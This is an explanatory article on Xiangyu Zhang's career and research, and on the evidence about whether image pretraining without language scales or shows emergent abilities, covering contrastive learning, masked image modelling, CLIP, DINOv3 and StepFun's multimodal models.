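# Xiangyu Zhang on why vision-only pretraining showed no emergence like that of language models

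## Who is Xiangyu Zhang, and how were image models pretrained around 2022?

Xiangyu Zhang (张祥雨) is a Chinese computer scientist who, with three others, co-authored ResNet, the 2015 design that made very deep neural networks practical to train. Zhang worked on image recognition for about a decade, then moved to StepFun (阶跃星辰), a Shanghai company that builds large language models and multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. As language models grew, they gained abilities that nobody had trained them for. Models trained only on images did not clearly do the same, and vision researchers in the early 2020s did not know whether the cause was the training methods, the data or images themselves.

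### Zhang's career

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering from Xi'an Jiaotong University in 2012 and a doctorate there in 2017, the latter in collaboration with Microsoft Research Asia, according to the university's *2 XJTU alumni awarded 2023 Future Science Prize* (2023). Zhang first joined Microsoft as an intern. According to a 2019 profile, reprinted by the university as *【校友建功立业风采】张祥雨*, the researcher Sun Jian gave three candidates a month to make a face detector ten times faster. Zhang did it in about three days and got the internship. In 2013 Sun steered Zhang from face detection to deep learning. Zhang spent two months reproducing AlexNet, the network that had revived interest in neural networks, and then wrote a training framework that could split one job across several graphics cards.

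ResNet came out of this group at Microsoft, and not out of Megvii, the face-recognition company where Zhang worked afterwards. The Future Science Prize's *2023 The Mathematics and Computer Science Prize Laureate* places the research in Beijing between 2012 and 2016, and CGTN (2023) adds that Zhang and Ren Shaoqing were interns in the team of Sun and Kaiming He. The problem was that a network needed more layers to improve, yet with more layers it stopped training properly. Zhang first tried a branching network that always kept one short route from input to output alongside much longer ones. Kaiming He judged that design too complicated and suggested reducing it to a simpler form. The result was a block that adds a learned correction F to its own input x:

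output = x + F(x)

The signal can skip F along a path with no parameters. According to the 2019 profile, Zhang reasoned that the shortest path through a network determines how easily the network trains, and the longest path determines what the network can do. The team's winning entry in the 2015 ImageNet competition used networks up to 152 layers deep.

Sun joined Megvii as chief scientist in July 2016, and Zhang followed after finishing the doctorate. At Megvii, Zhang and Zhou Xinyu designed ShuffleNet, a network that needs little enough computation to run on phones. It divides its internal channels into groups, computes within each group, and then shuffles the channels so that information can cross between groups. By 2019 Zhang led Megvii's base-model group of more than thirty people and had turned to automated network design, in which one large network is trained once and its weights are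 reused for every smaller design under consideration.

Zhang probably moved to StepFun in the second half of 2023. Jiang Daxin, formerly a Microsoft vice-president, had founded the company that April. Xi'an Jiaotong University still described Zhang as a group head at Megvii in August, though if that description was out of date, the move could have been earlier. An engineer who joined StepFun that December told Huxiu, for *阶跃星辰* (2026), that Zhang's presence was one attraction. The same article calls Zhang the key figure on the algorithm side of the early company. Zhang remains its chief scientist. Zheng (2026), in *反思“窄而深”*, covers a discussion at Tsinghua University in which Zhang described the design of Step 5, a model of about 600 billion parameters that StepFun released on 1 December 2026.

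### Contrastive learning

In the ResNet years, pretraining an image model meant supervised training. A network learned to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs into 1,000 categories, and engineers then adapted it to other jobs, such as finding pedestrians in a street scene. Self-supervised pretraining drops the human labels and builds a task from the images themselves. Han Hu (2022), in *视觉Transformer年度进展评述*, presented at a vision conference in Tianjin, gave one argument for this approach, that an image contains much more information than its label. One of 1,000 labels conveys about 10 bits. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours holds 150,528 numbers, and a large network has the capacity to learn from far more than the label.

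Contrastive learning was the leading approach at the start of the decade. Ting Chen and colleagues at Google published a simple version, SimCLR, in 2020. It makes two altered copies of each photograph in a batch by randomly cropping it, shifting its colours and blurring it. A network called an encoder turns each copy into a list of numbers called a representation. The program then measures how similar each pair of representations is, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training raises the similarity between copies of the same photograph and lowers it between copies of different ones.

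The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is for each copy

loss = −log( exp(s₊/t) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/t) )

Here s₊ is the similarity to the matching copy, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates, including the matching one. The temperature t sets how sharply the formula separates high similarities from low ones. Suppose the matching copy has a similarity of 0.8, two other images have 0.2 and 0.1, and t is 0.5. The three exponentials are exp(1.6) ≈ 4.95, exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49 and exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22. The matching copy's share of the total is 4.95/7.67, or about 0.65, so the loss is −log 0.65, or about 0.44. If all three candidates were equally similar, the loss would be log 3, or about 1.10. With t at 0.1, the original similarities would give a loss of only 0.003, because at a low temperature the loss comes almost entirely from images that the encoder still confuses with the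 matching copy.

The non-matching images are there for a reason. If training only rewarded agreement between copies, the encoder could give every photograph the same representation and score perfectly. SimCLR's largest batches held 8,192 photographs, which meant 16,382 wrong candidates for each right one. (BYOL, a method from DeepMind in the same year, managed without wrong candidates by training one network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.)

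What the encoder learns depends heavily on which alterations the designer picks. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour balance, and Chen and colleagues found that an encoder could match them on colour alone, learning little about the objects. Distorting the colours prevented this, but it also made the representation more invariant to colour, meaning that it changes less when the colours do. This helps the encoder recognise a car but makes it harder to tell apart two flowers that differ only in hue. The images don't determine which of these matters, so the designer has to decide before training starts.

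### Masked image modelling

The other main approach hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. It is modeled on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which learned by restoring words missing from sentences. Hu traces the image version from OpenAI's Image GPT in June 2020 to Microsoft's BEiT a year later. BEiT first converted pieces of an image into codes from a fixed list, so that BERT's method could be used unchanged. A burst of similar systems followed in October and November 2021, including the masked autoencoder (MAE) by Kaiming He and colleagues at Meta.

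MAE works directly on pixels. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It hides three quarters of the patches at random and passes only the other 49 to the encoder, a vision Transformer in which the representation of each patch can draw on all the others. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's 49 outputs, a placeholder for each hidden patch, and a marker of where each patch belongs. For each hidden patch, it predicts 768 numbers, one for each of three colours at 256 pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values, over the hidden patches only. After pretraining, engineers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

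BERT hid about 15% of the words in its text, while MAE hides about 75% of the patches in an image. MAE hides more because neighbouring parts of a photograph are so similar that, with only a few patches missing, a network could fill them in by extending the surrounding texture, without recognizing what the picture shows. The encoder skips the hidden patches, so it needs much less computation. MAE also relies far less than SimCLR on a designer's list of alterations, since random cropping is enough. But its use of squared error on pixels introduces a different bias, giving a patch of grass about as much weight as a patch of face.

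In August 2022, Hu's list of open questions in the field included why masked image modelling worked and how it would scale with more data. Zhang was also working on why it worked. The dblp bibliography of Zhang's papers, *Xiangyu Zhang 0005*, includes a CVPR 2023 paper with Xiangwen Kong on understanding masked image modelling.

### Next-token prediction and the use of a finished model

GPT language models train on a simpler task: predicting the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If p is 0.65, the loss is about 0.43.

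That is nearly the figure from the contrastive example, and the formulas are similar too. Both penalise the model when the share it gives to the right answer falls short of 1. But a contrastive encoder only has to learn enough to tell its photograph's match from the other images in the batch. A language model has to pick the next word from its whole vocabulary, which may require grammar, a date, the result of a sum or a guess at what a character in a story wants, depending on the sentence.

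The bigger practical difference is that, after training, a user can give a language model a new task in words. If the user types three English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the French for the fourth. This works without changing the model's parameters because the request and the answer are both text, and the model learned to continue text.

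An encoder from SimCLR or MAE, by contrast, turns a photograph into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them for the larger encoder in MAE's main experiments. One can compare these lists directly, for instance to find similar pictures, but to identify a dog's breed, someone usually has to collect labelled photographs of dogs and train further. One method trains a simple classifier on the encoder's output and leaves the encoder unchanged. Another, fine-tuning, adjusts the encoder too. In those MAE experiments, the first method reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet and fine-tuning reached 84.9%, so a good deal of MAE's usefulness depended on adapting the encoder to the task.

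Changing the training objective alone does not remove the obstacle. Image GPT used next-token prediction, with pixels in place of words. It could complete the lower half of a picture from the upper half, but nobody could ask it a question in words, because it was trained without text.

### CLIP and language supervision

OpenAI's CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues described in 2021, keeps the contrastive loss but matches each photograph with the text that accompanied it online, instead of with another copy of the same photograph. One encoder turns images into lists of numbers, and another turns text into lists of the same length. For a batch of N pairs, the program computes all N × N similarities between images and captions. The loss averages the error in identifying each image's caption among the N captions and the error in identifying each caption's image among the N images. OpenAI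 trained CLIP on 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768.

This is language supervision, and it changes which features the encoder learns. Two photographs of different dogs, which SimCLR pushes apart as different images, may have nearly the same caption. The text also lets a user sort photographs into new categories without further training, which SimCLR and MAE do not. The user writes a short caption for each category, such as "a photo of a beagle", and picks the one CLIP rates closest to the image. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train that model.

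CLIP still only ranks captions supplied to it and cannot compose an answer. Many later multimodal models therefore use CLIP's image half as a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numerical representations, and pass these to a language model that writes the answer.

### Two senses of "emergent"

The abilities that set language models apart are called "emergent," a word people use in two ways. The strict definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they add that one could not have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller models.

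One of their examples is an arithmetic test in which models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones, after a few worked examples in the prompt. The smaller versions of GPT-3 score close to zero, and making them several times larger barely helps. Accuracy starts to rise noticeably at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² training operations. For LaMDA, a Google model, this happens at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-3, the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got about four in five. Other researchers have since disputed whether such jumps come from the models or from scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

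In the looser sense, an ability is emergent if training did not directly target it, whether it appears suddenly or improves gradually with scale. Arithmetic in GPT-3 is emergent in this sense too, since the model was trained only to continue text. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's categories, so its ability to sort images into them is arguably emergent in the loose sense. But when Radford and colleagues compared five CLIP models across a 44-fold range of computing power, the average error over dozens of such tests fell smoothly, without the threshold that the strict definition requires.

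## Why did Zhang turn from pure vision to language and multimodal models?

Zhang discussed the move away from pure vision in a Mandarin podcast interview in about June 2025, but no transcript of it has surfaced, so the argument below is a reconstruction, and the evidence for it comes mostly from papers that Zhang co-wrote. It goes roughly like this:

1. Contrastive learning and masked image modelling both teach an encoder to ignore certain changes to an image, such as cropping or missing patches, and a person picks those changes before training starts.
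2. Once the encoder ignores them reliably, more images add little.
3. People write text to ask, explain and instruct, so a model that learns to continue text learns to understand requests and to answer them in one and the same task.
4. A photograph only records what was in front of the camera.
5. A larger vision-only model will therefore not gain abilities like those of a large language model, and anyone who wants such abilities from images has to bring in language.

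An encoder may still have a lot to learn even if a person chooses which changes it should ignore. To give a half-hidden bicycle the same representation as a whole one, it has to learn a lot about what bicycles look like, and many other things can be half hidden too. How quickly the returns from more images shrink has to be measured. The claim about photographs also has exceptions, because many pictures online are screenshots, diagrams or scanned pages that people made to communicate.

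### Masking as a chosen invariance

Xiangwen Kong and Zhang posted *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* in August 2022, about when Zhang is said to have lost faith in the approach. The paper bears directly on the claim that a person picks what the encoder learns to ignore. That claim is easy to accept for contrastive learning, where the designer chooses the alterations, but it seems to fit masked image modelling less well, because the network fills in real pixels. Assran and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *Self Supervised Learning From Images With a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, separating "invariance-based" methods, which depend on hand-crafted alterations, from generative methods.

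Kong and Zhang argued that the two are closer than they look. For MAE, call the visible patches v, the hidden ones h, the encoder E and the decoder D. The loss is then

loss = ‖D(E(v)) − h‖²

Now suppose that another encoder and decoder, E′ and D′, can take the hidden patches as input and reproduce them, so that D′(E′(h)) is approximately h. Putting this in place of h gives

loss ≈ ‖D(E(v)) − D′(E′(h))‖²

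This has the same layout as SimCLR. Two altered copies of one photograph go in, one with 49 patches and the other with the remaining 147, and training penalises disagreement between the outputs. The decoders and the squared difference together measure similarity. On this reading, MAE teaches its encoder occlusion invariance, meaning that an object's representation should stay much the same when something covers part of it. The designer still chooses the alteration, here the random mask.

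A network that simply copies its input satisfies the assumption about E′ and D′, so almost any prediction task can be rewritten as invariance learning. One could describe GPT, for example, as learning matching representations for the beginning of a sentence and its next word. If so, the label "invariance learning" cannot by itself explain why language models gained abilities that image models did not. The explanation would have to lie in what is hidden from the model during training. A hidden patch of lawn is mostly texture, whereas a writer chose the hidden word in a recipe or a proof for its meaning.

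The experiments give the interpretation more support. Kong and Zhang kept MAE's masks but changed how training compared the two sides, including a version that replaced pixel error with a contrastive loss. The result depended mainly on the masking and little on the choice of comparison. They concluded that masked pretraining gives a vision Transformer a good starting point for further training, even though the features it learns may be "less semantic", or less closely tied to what the objects are. That fits MAE's own results, where a simple classifier on a fixed encoder did much worse than fine-tuning.

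By the summer of 2022, Zhang had argued in print that masked image modelling, then the most popular new method in the field, was another way of teaching a hand-picked invariance. The paper's abstract ends with the hope of inspiring better self-supervised methods for vision, and the paper does not describe the approach as a dead end.

### Does more data help?

A February 2023 paper, *Contrast with Reconstruct*, comes closer to the claim about data. Zekun Qi and six colleagues, including Zhang, compared contrastive and generative pretraining on three-dimensional shapes stored as clouds of points. For generative pretraining, they hid parts of each shape and trained a network to restore them. This network learned usefully from a small collection of shapes but gained less from a larger one than the contrastive network did. The contrastive network overfitted when data was scarce, meaning that it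 fitted the training shapes too closely and transferred badly to new ones.

This supports half of the reconstructed argument and counts against the other half. Masked prediction did scale poorly with data, as the argument requires, but contrastive learning scaled better, even though its invariances are more obviously hand-picked. If choosing the invariance in advance limited the value of data, we would expect the contrastive network to stop improving first. The evidence also comes from 3D shapes rather than photographs. Collections of 3D shapes at the time were tiny compared with collections of images, and a method that stops improving over tens of thousands of shapes might behave differently over a hundred million pictures.

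Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train one network on both tasks. For the contrastive task, they matched each shape with a picture of the object and a short text as well as with other shapes, so text was already part of the training before Zhang turned to language and multimodal models. The combined method reached 91.26% accuracy on a test of recognising scanned real-world objects.

Doubts about masked pretraining and data were not peculiar to Zhang's group. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, mention arguments then in circulation that the method could not benefit from large datasets, and set out to test them. (The Zhang of that paper is Zheng Zhang of Microsoft Research Asia.)

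### A gradual turn

If Zhang gave up on pure vision in 2022, his publications took a while to reflect it. In December 2022, Yuxuan Cai, Zhang and others released *Reversible Column Networks*, a vision architecture whose largest version has about two billion parameters and reached 90.0% on ImageNet. Someone who had already decided that bigger vision models were not worth pursuing would be unlikely to build and train one that large, though the work must have started well before publication.

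In September 2023 Qi Han, Cai and Zhang followed it with *RevColV2*, which is about masked image modelling itself and does not depend on language. It addresses a narrow problem with MAE, which is that engineers who discard the decoder fine-tune only part of the network they pretrained. RevColV2 keeps both the encoder and the decoder. The larger model reached 88.4% on ImageNet after a further round of training on labelled images.

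DreamLLM, a model that reads and produces text and pictures together, came out the same month, and Zhang was again a co-author. The overlap doesn't show that Zhang was undecided, because Zhang led a large group that could follow several lines of work at once. But it suggests that "left pure vision around 2022" more likely describes when Zhang's views changed than when Zhang's work did.

Zhang's move to StepFun cannot fully explain his turn to language. DreamLLM and Vary, another of his multimodal papers from the end of 2023, both list Megvii among their institutions, so his colleagues there were also building on language models.

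### DreamLLM

Runpei Dong and thirteen colleagues, including Kong and Zhang, described the system in *DreamLLM*. Of all Zhang's papers, it comes closest to the idea that language can join understanding with generation. Most multimodal models of the time could answer questions about a picture but not draw one. Those that could draw usually had a language model predict CLIP's numerical representation of the desired picture, then passed this to an image generator. Dong and colleagues objected that CLIP's representations mostly keep what a picture has in common with its caption. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" may leave out the dog's posture, the light and everything in the background. Training a language model to predict CLIP's representations doesn't teach it the details they omit.

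DreamLLM starts from Vicuna, a language model with seven billion parameters, and trains it on documents in which text and images alternate, as on a web page. For the text, it uses ordinary next-token prediction. At each picture, the model has to output a special marker, so it learns where pictures belong. It then processes 64 learned query vectors, and the results go to Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, in place of a written prompt.

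Stable Diffusion makes images by removing noise. In training, the program adds random noise ε to a compressed version of the document's real picture and asks the generator to estimate that noise, given the 64 vectors c:

loss = ‖ε − ε̂(noisy picture, c)‖²

The generator's parameters stay fixed. The error passes back through the generator to the vectors and the language model, which learns to supply information that makes the real picture easier to recover. When DreamLLM writes a new document, it encodes each picture after drawing it and adds the encoding to the context, so that the next paragraph can refer to the picture.

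Stable Diffusion generated better images when DreamLLM controlled it. On a standard set of captioned photographs, the usual measure of distance between generated and real images fell from 12.43 to 8.46. The generator was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from a better interpretation of the caption.

Zhang's supposed argument also needs the reverse effect, that learning to draw improves understanding. DreamLLM scored 49.1 on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and 35.9 on MM-Vet, which asks for open answers. These were strong results for a model of its size in 2023, but the language model, the encoder and the training data all contributed to them. However, Dong and colleagues also compared joint training with training for comprehension alone, and the joint version did better. This is evidence for a link between the two abilities, although it comes from one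 system at one size.

DreamLLM still uses CLIP's encoder to read input images, although it rejects CLIP's representations as a target for generating images. An encoder trained with captions was the practical choice for recognising what is in an image, which gives some support to the view that vision alone was not enough.

### Using text to train the eye

In *Vary* (December 2023), Haoran Wei, Zhang and colleagues examined the shortcomings of CLIP's encoder. CLIP learns from image captions, which rarely repeat all the words on a photographed page. A language model that depends on CLIP may therefore identify an image as an invoice but be unable to read the text.

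Wei and colleagues trained a second encoder to fill the gap. They attached it to a small language model of 125 million parameters and trained the pair to write out the contents of pages and charts by next-token prediction. Predicting the next word of a dense page requires the encoder to keep the shapes of the letters and their order. After this training, they discarded the small language model and ran the new encoder alongside CLIP's in a larger system. With a seven-billion-parameter language model, that system scored 78.2% on DocVQA, a test of answering questions about scanned documents.

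Here the language-model objective shapes the vision encoder, so designers don't have to decide which image alterations, such as changes in colour or cropping, the encoder should ignore. But they still make much of the same choice when they select the text. Training on captions made CLIP's encoder good at naming objects, while training on transcripts made Vary's good at reading.

### The work at StepFun

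StepFun's plans follow the order the argument would suggest. According to KrASIA's *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?*, the company planned to move from single-modality models to multimodal ones, then to models that unite understanding with generation, and then to world models, which predict how an environment will change. Jiang Daxin, the chief executive, said the roadmap was not subject to change. Zhang may well have helped draw it up, but the account comes from Jiang, and many other companies were moving in the same direction.

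NextStep-1, which StepFun released in August 2025 with Zhang among dozens of authors, applies next-token prediction to pictures, as Image GPT did. Unlike Image GPT, it puts words and pieces of the picture in one sequence and starts from an already trained language model with 14 billion parameters. A picture has no natural vocabulary, so the model uses a small additional network to output a list of continuous numbers for each piece.

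The team tried versions of the small additional network with 40, 157 and 528 million parameters and found that they behaved similarly. They concluded that the language-model backbone determines what the picture will contain, and that the small network only turns the backbone's output into image data. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the objects, numbers and colours specified in the prompt, NextStep-1 scored 0.73 out of 1 when it could first work through the prompt in words. The system makes and edits pictures, so its results don't show whether drawing helps a model understand them.

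*Open Vision Reasoner*, a July 2025 paper by Yana Wei, Zhang and colleagues, is more relevant to emergence. They took a seven-billion-parameter model that could already handle images and text and fine-tuned it on a large amount of written reasoning with no pictures. They then ran nearly 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on problems with pictures. Habits from the written examples carried over to images early on. For instance, the model began to go back and check what it had seen in a diagram, which the text-only examples could not have shown it how to do. It later scored 51.8% on MathVision, a set of competition problems with figures.

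This is emergence in the loose sense, and it came from language, which fits Zhang's argument well. But it can't show what a model trained on images alone might have learned at a similar scale, because the starting model had already been trained extensively on both images and text.

STEP3-VL-10B, a model of about ten billion parameters, applies the same approach in a finished product. DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reported its open release on 20 January 2026 and said it could do complex reasoning on a user's own device. The model combines Alibaba's Qwen3-8B language model with a vision encoder from Meta's Perception Encoder family, in a version that Meta had tuned to work with a language model. StepFun trained both together on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed data without freezing either, so errors in predicting text could keep changing the encoder. The model scored 80.11% on MMMU, a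 test of college-level questions with images, when it combined several parallel attempts at each question.

The choice of encoder fits the argument, but it's weak evidence that the argument was the reason. A large team built STEP3-VL-10B, and a company in a hurry would probably pick an encoder that already works with language models, whatever it thought about the future of self-supervised vision. The link is stronger for DreamLLM, which argues explicitly for training understanding and generation together, and for Kong and Zhang's work on masking, which had only two authors.

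### Beyond text

Zhang does not seem to regard text as the final way to represent the world. Zheng reports that in the December 2026 discussion at Tsinghua, Zhang called computer code one way of representing the physical world but did not want to believe it was the final one. Zhang said that the human brain obviously doesn't understand the world through code, and that there must be a more fundamental representation that is also easier to learn.

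The remark was about code and doesn't necessarily apply to all language. Still, it fits poorly with the strong version of the argument, that images are inherently a poor source of knowledge. It fits better with the view that nobody has yet found the right thing to train a vision model to predict. Meanwhile, StepFun was advertising for robotics researchers. On its website, Zheng found a plan to teach its language-based models spatial geometry and the physics of contact, using simulations and agents that write code to control robots.

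## Does image pretraining without language scale poorly?

In 2022 the evidence was mixed enough for a sceptic to say yes. Meta had run the largest experiment with SEER, a family of image models trained without labels or captions. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) introduced the first version, which learned from two billion random internet images. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), Goyal, Duval and colleagues enlarged the network to ten billion parameters and trained it on a billion random public Instagram pictures, which they did not filter or rebalance and showed to the network only once each.

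SEER's training method is related to contrastive learning. It makes altered copies of a picture, compares each copy's representation with 16,000 learned reference points, and trains the network to predict from one copy which reference points another copy will match.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a SEER model with 693 million parameters on the same data. With both models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the fourteen-fold increase in size raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.8%. The gain was larger on difficult test sets. On photographs collected because they fool classifiers, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.7%. Across the whole family, which started at 40 million parameters, accuracy on difficult test sets grew roughly with the logarithm of model size.

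So SEER did scale, but inefficiently. With a simple classifier on the fixed encoder, the ten-billion-parameter model reached 79.8% on ImageNet, while DINO, a self-supervised model with 85 million parameters, reached 80.1%. DINO had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet's own pictures, but a researcher planning a budget in 2022 would still have noticed that a network over a hundred times larger did no better. Goyal and colleagues also cited earlier work in which a billion-parameter model stopped improving after 32 million images.

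### Masked image modelling in 2022 and 2023

Xie and colleagues concluded that masked image modelling benefits from more data and called the contrary view a misconception, but their results support this only up to a point. They pretrained networks of 49 million to about one billion parameters on collections of 128,000 to 14.2 million images, then fine-tuned them. A 655-million-parameter network reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on a fifth of ImageNet's images and 86.3% after pretraining on all 1.28 million, but stayed at 86.3% with 14.2 million. The billion-parameter network stayed at 86.5% over the same eleven-fold increase.

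The large networks clearly did worse when data was scarce. One that had memorised a small collection filled in black hair on a dog whose visible parts were all white, because that photograph was in its training data. This shows that 128,000 pictures are too few, but not that ten million are better than one million.

The flat results may partly reflect the set-up. Even the longest runs processed only about a billion images, counting repeats. That is 800 passes over ImageNet but only 72 over the larger collection, so the larger collection may have needed a longer run. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet's labels can also hide differences between encoders. Xie and colleagues did find that the pretraining loss on unseen images predicted later accuracy well, a property that language-model developers rely on. The correlation was −0.90 on ImageNet for networks that had not overfitted.

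Han Hu (2023) was more optimistic in *视觉自监督学习年度进展评述*, a review presented in Wuxi that June. It listed as one of the year's findings that masking suits large models. The main example was Microsoft's Swin V2-G, which has three billion parameters. It needed a tenth as much training and a fortieth as much labelled data as a 1.8-billion-parameter model that had learned from labels.

Hu explained this by extending the 2022 review's information argument to captions. Picking one caption out of a million conveys about 20 bits, far less than an image holds. The argument is weaker than it looks, since a network can use its capacity to model texture and camera noise without learning anything useful.

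Hu's own figures also show how much the gains from masking depended on language. For a standard encoder, the best ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.2% with the first masked systems to 85.6% with the latest. Two thirds of that gain, from 84.0% to 85.6%, came from systems that predicted CLIP's representations of the hidden patches instead of their pixels. CLIP learned those representations from images paired with captions.

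### The same images with and without captions

Until 2025, comparisons between CLIP and self-supervised encoders were flawed because the two kinds of model usually trained on different data. CLIP-style models used billions of varied web images, while self-supervised models used ImageNet or collections built to resemble it. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by training both kinds on the same two billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's dataset. They trained CLIP on the images with their captions and DINOv2 on the images alone. DINOv2 works much like BYOL but also has the network match its slowly changing copy on hidden patches. Both kinds of model ranged from one to seven billion parameters.

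To test an encoder, they froze it and attached it to Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta. They first trained a small adapter network to convert the encoder's output into a form Llama could use, then trained the adapter and Llama together on instructions about images. They tested the resulting system on 16 visual question answering tests in four equal groups: general questions, questions that need outside knowledge, questions about text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions that depend on looking closely at the scene.

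The average score of the self-supervised encoders rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. CLIP's average score mostly stopped rising after three billion parameters, and the self-supervised encoders scored higher than CLIP from five billion up. Most of their improvement came on text and charts and on vision-centric questions.

Fan and colleagues then varied how long the seven-billion-parameter encoder trained, from one billion images to eight billion, counting repeats. Scores on knowledge and vision-centric questions levelled off after two billion images, and scores on general questions after four billion. Scores on text and chart questions kept rising up to eight billion, by which point the encoder had caught up with a CLIP model of the same size.

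MAE also improved steadily with model size, up to five billion parameters, the largest they tried, and it did better than DINOv2 on text and charts at every size. This is evidence against the view that masking in particular cannot scale.

Two further results help explain why the field had been pessimistic. When Fan and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet instead of web images, models of one, two and three billion parameters showed no improvement with size. And on classic tests such as ImageNet classification, even the web-trained models improved only modestly as they grew. A researcher who used the usual data and the usual tests would have seen little sign of scaling. (SEER is a partial exception, since it had a billion varied images.)

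The text and chart result is the most surprising, because these encoders were trained without language. Fan and colleagues suspected that the encoders were learning from signs, labels and diagrams in web images. To test this, they used a small multimodal model to select only images containing charts, tables or documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection, or about 26 million images. A two-billion-parameter encoder trained on these for the same number of steps scored 40.4 on text and charts, up from 26.8 with the full collection. CLIP at that size scored 36.1. On ChartQA, a test of questions about charts, the self-supervised encoder's score rose from 23.3 to 47.5, while its average for general questions fell from 72.8 to 70.7.

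The comparison with CLIP is not quite fair, because CLIP was not trained on the filtered images. Still, the experiment shows that an encoder can learn to preserve written text without captions if its training images contain enough of it. It also shows that the result depends heavily on how people select those images.

### DINOv3

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) wanted scale to do for vision what it had done for language models, and cited those models' "emerging properties" as inspiration. Their largest encoder has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as DINOv2's. They began with about 17 billion Instagram images, grouped them by visual similarity, and sampled evenly from the groups to get 1.689 billion. They added images that resembled those in selected existing datasets, and some of the datasets themselves. ImageNet alone supplied a tenth of the training batches.

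In shorter trial runs, an encoder trained on the raw pool correctly identified 70.1% of plants and animals in iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, while one trained on the selected mixture identified 87.0%. If these figures are a guide, simply adding random pictures is a poor way to scale, which may be part of what limited SEER.

Longer training also made the encoder worse at segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a category such as road or sky. ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but segmentation declined after about 200,000 steps. The representations of individual patches were becoming more like that of the whole image and losing information about what was where. This is roughly what one would expect from Zhang's argument about chosen invariances, since training an encoder to give two crops of a picture the same representation encourages it to discard local detail.

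Siméoni and colleagues fixed it with an extra loss, which they call Gram anchoring:

loss = ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖²

Each row of X is the current network's representation of one patch, scaled to length 1, and Y holds the same for an earlier version of the network, saved before the damage. Each entry of XXᵀ is the similarity between two patches. The loss keeps these similarities close to the earlier ones but lets the representations change in other ways. In their trials, the loss raised the segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 0.3 points.

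The table compares the finished model with other encoders, all frozen and with only a linear layer trained on top. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder learned from captions. Web-DINO is the seven-billion-parameter model by Fan and colleagues.

| Encoder | Captions in training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (ADE20K) | Depth error (NYUv2, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
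| Perception Encoder | yes | 89.3 | 38.9 | 0.590 |
| SigLIP 2 | yes | 89.1 | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| Web-DINO | no | 85.9 | 42.7 | 0.466 |
| DINOv2 | no | 87.3 | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| DINOv3 | no | 88.4 | 55.9 | 0.309 |

DINOv3 nearly matches the caption-trained encoders at classifying images and is far better at determining where things are in them. With a small detector on top of the frozen encoder, it set a record for object detection on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. Web-DINO is about as large as DINOv3 and does much worse on every measure, so size alone did not produce these results.

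The method also works on images that rarely have captions. Siméoni and colleagues trained a version on 493 million satellite images and used it to estimate the height of forests in France. The average error fell to 2.02 metres, from 2.42 for the previous approach. A version with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate the large one, had an average error of 2.07 metres.

### Predicting pixels at scale

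DINOv3 predicts representations rather than pixels. Pixio, another Meta model, predicts pixels, as the earlier MAE did. It has 5.4 billion parameters and was trained on two billion web images (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*).

Yang and colleagues first investigated why MAE had done badly at this scale. In a 32-layer MAE encoder, the representations were most useful at about layer 20 and got worse after that. They suspected that MAE's small decoder could not reconstruct the pixels by itself, so the encoder's last layers were doing part of the reconstruction. They made the decoder four times deeper. They also hid square blocks of 16 patches, which are harder to copy from their surroundings than single patches, and gave the encoder eight vectors for summarising the whole image instead of one.

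The original MAE, trained on the same two billion images, scored 37.2 on segmentation, against 46.8 for a redesigned model of the same size. Someone who scaled up MAE as published would have been disappointed, but would have been wrong to blame pixel prediction in general.

The results for data are less encouraging. With the amount of training held fixed, switching from 13 million images from labelled datasets to two billion unselected web images changed the segmentation score from 44.8 to 44.7. The score rose to 46.8 only after Yang and colleagues favoured images that an earlier model had reconstructed poorly and removed many that were mostly text. Fan and colleagues had instead improved their results by keeping the text, because they wanted an encoder that could help answer questions about documents.

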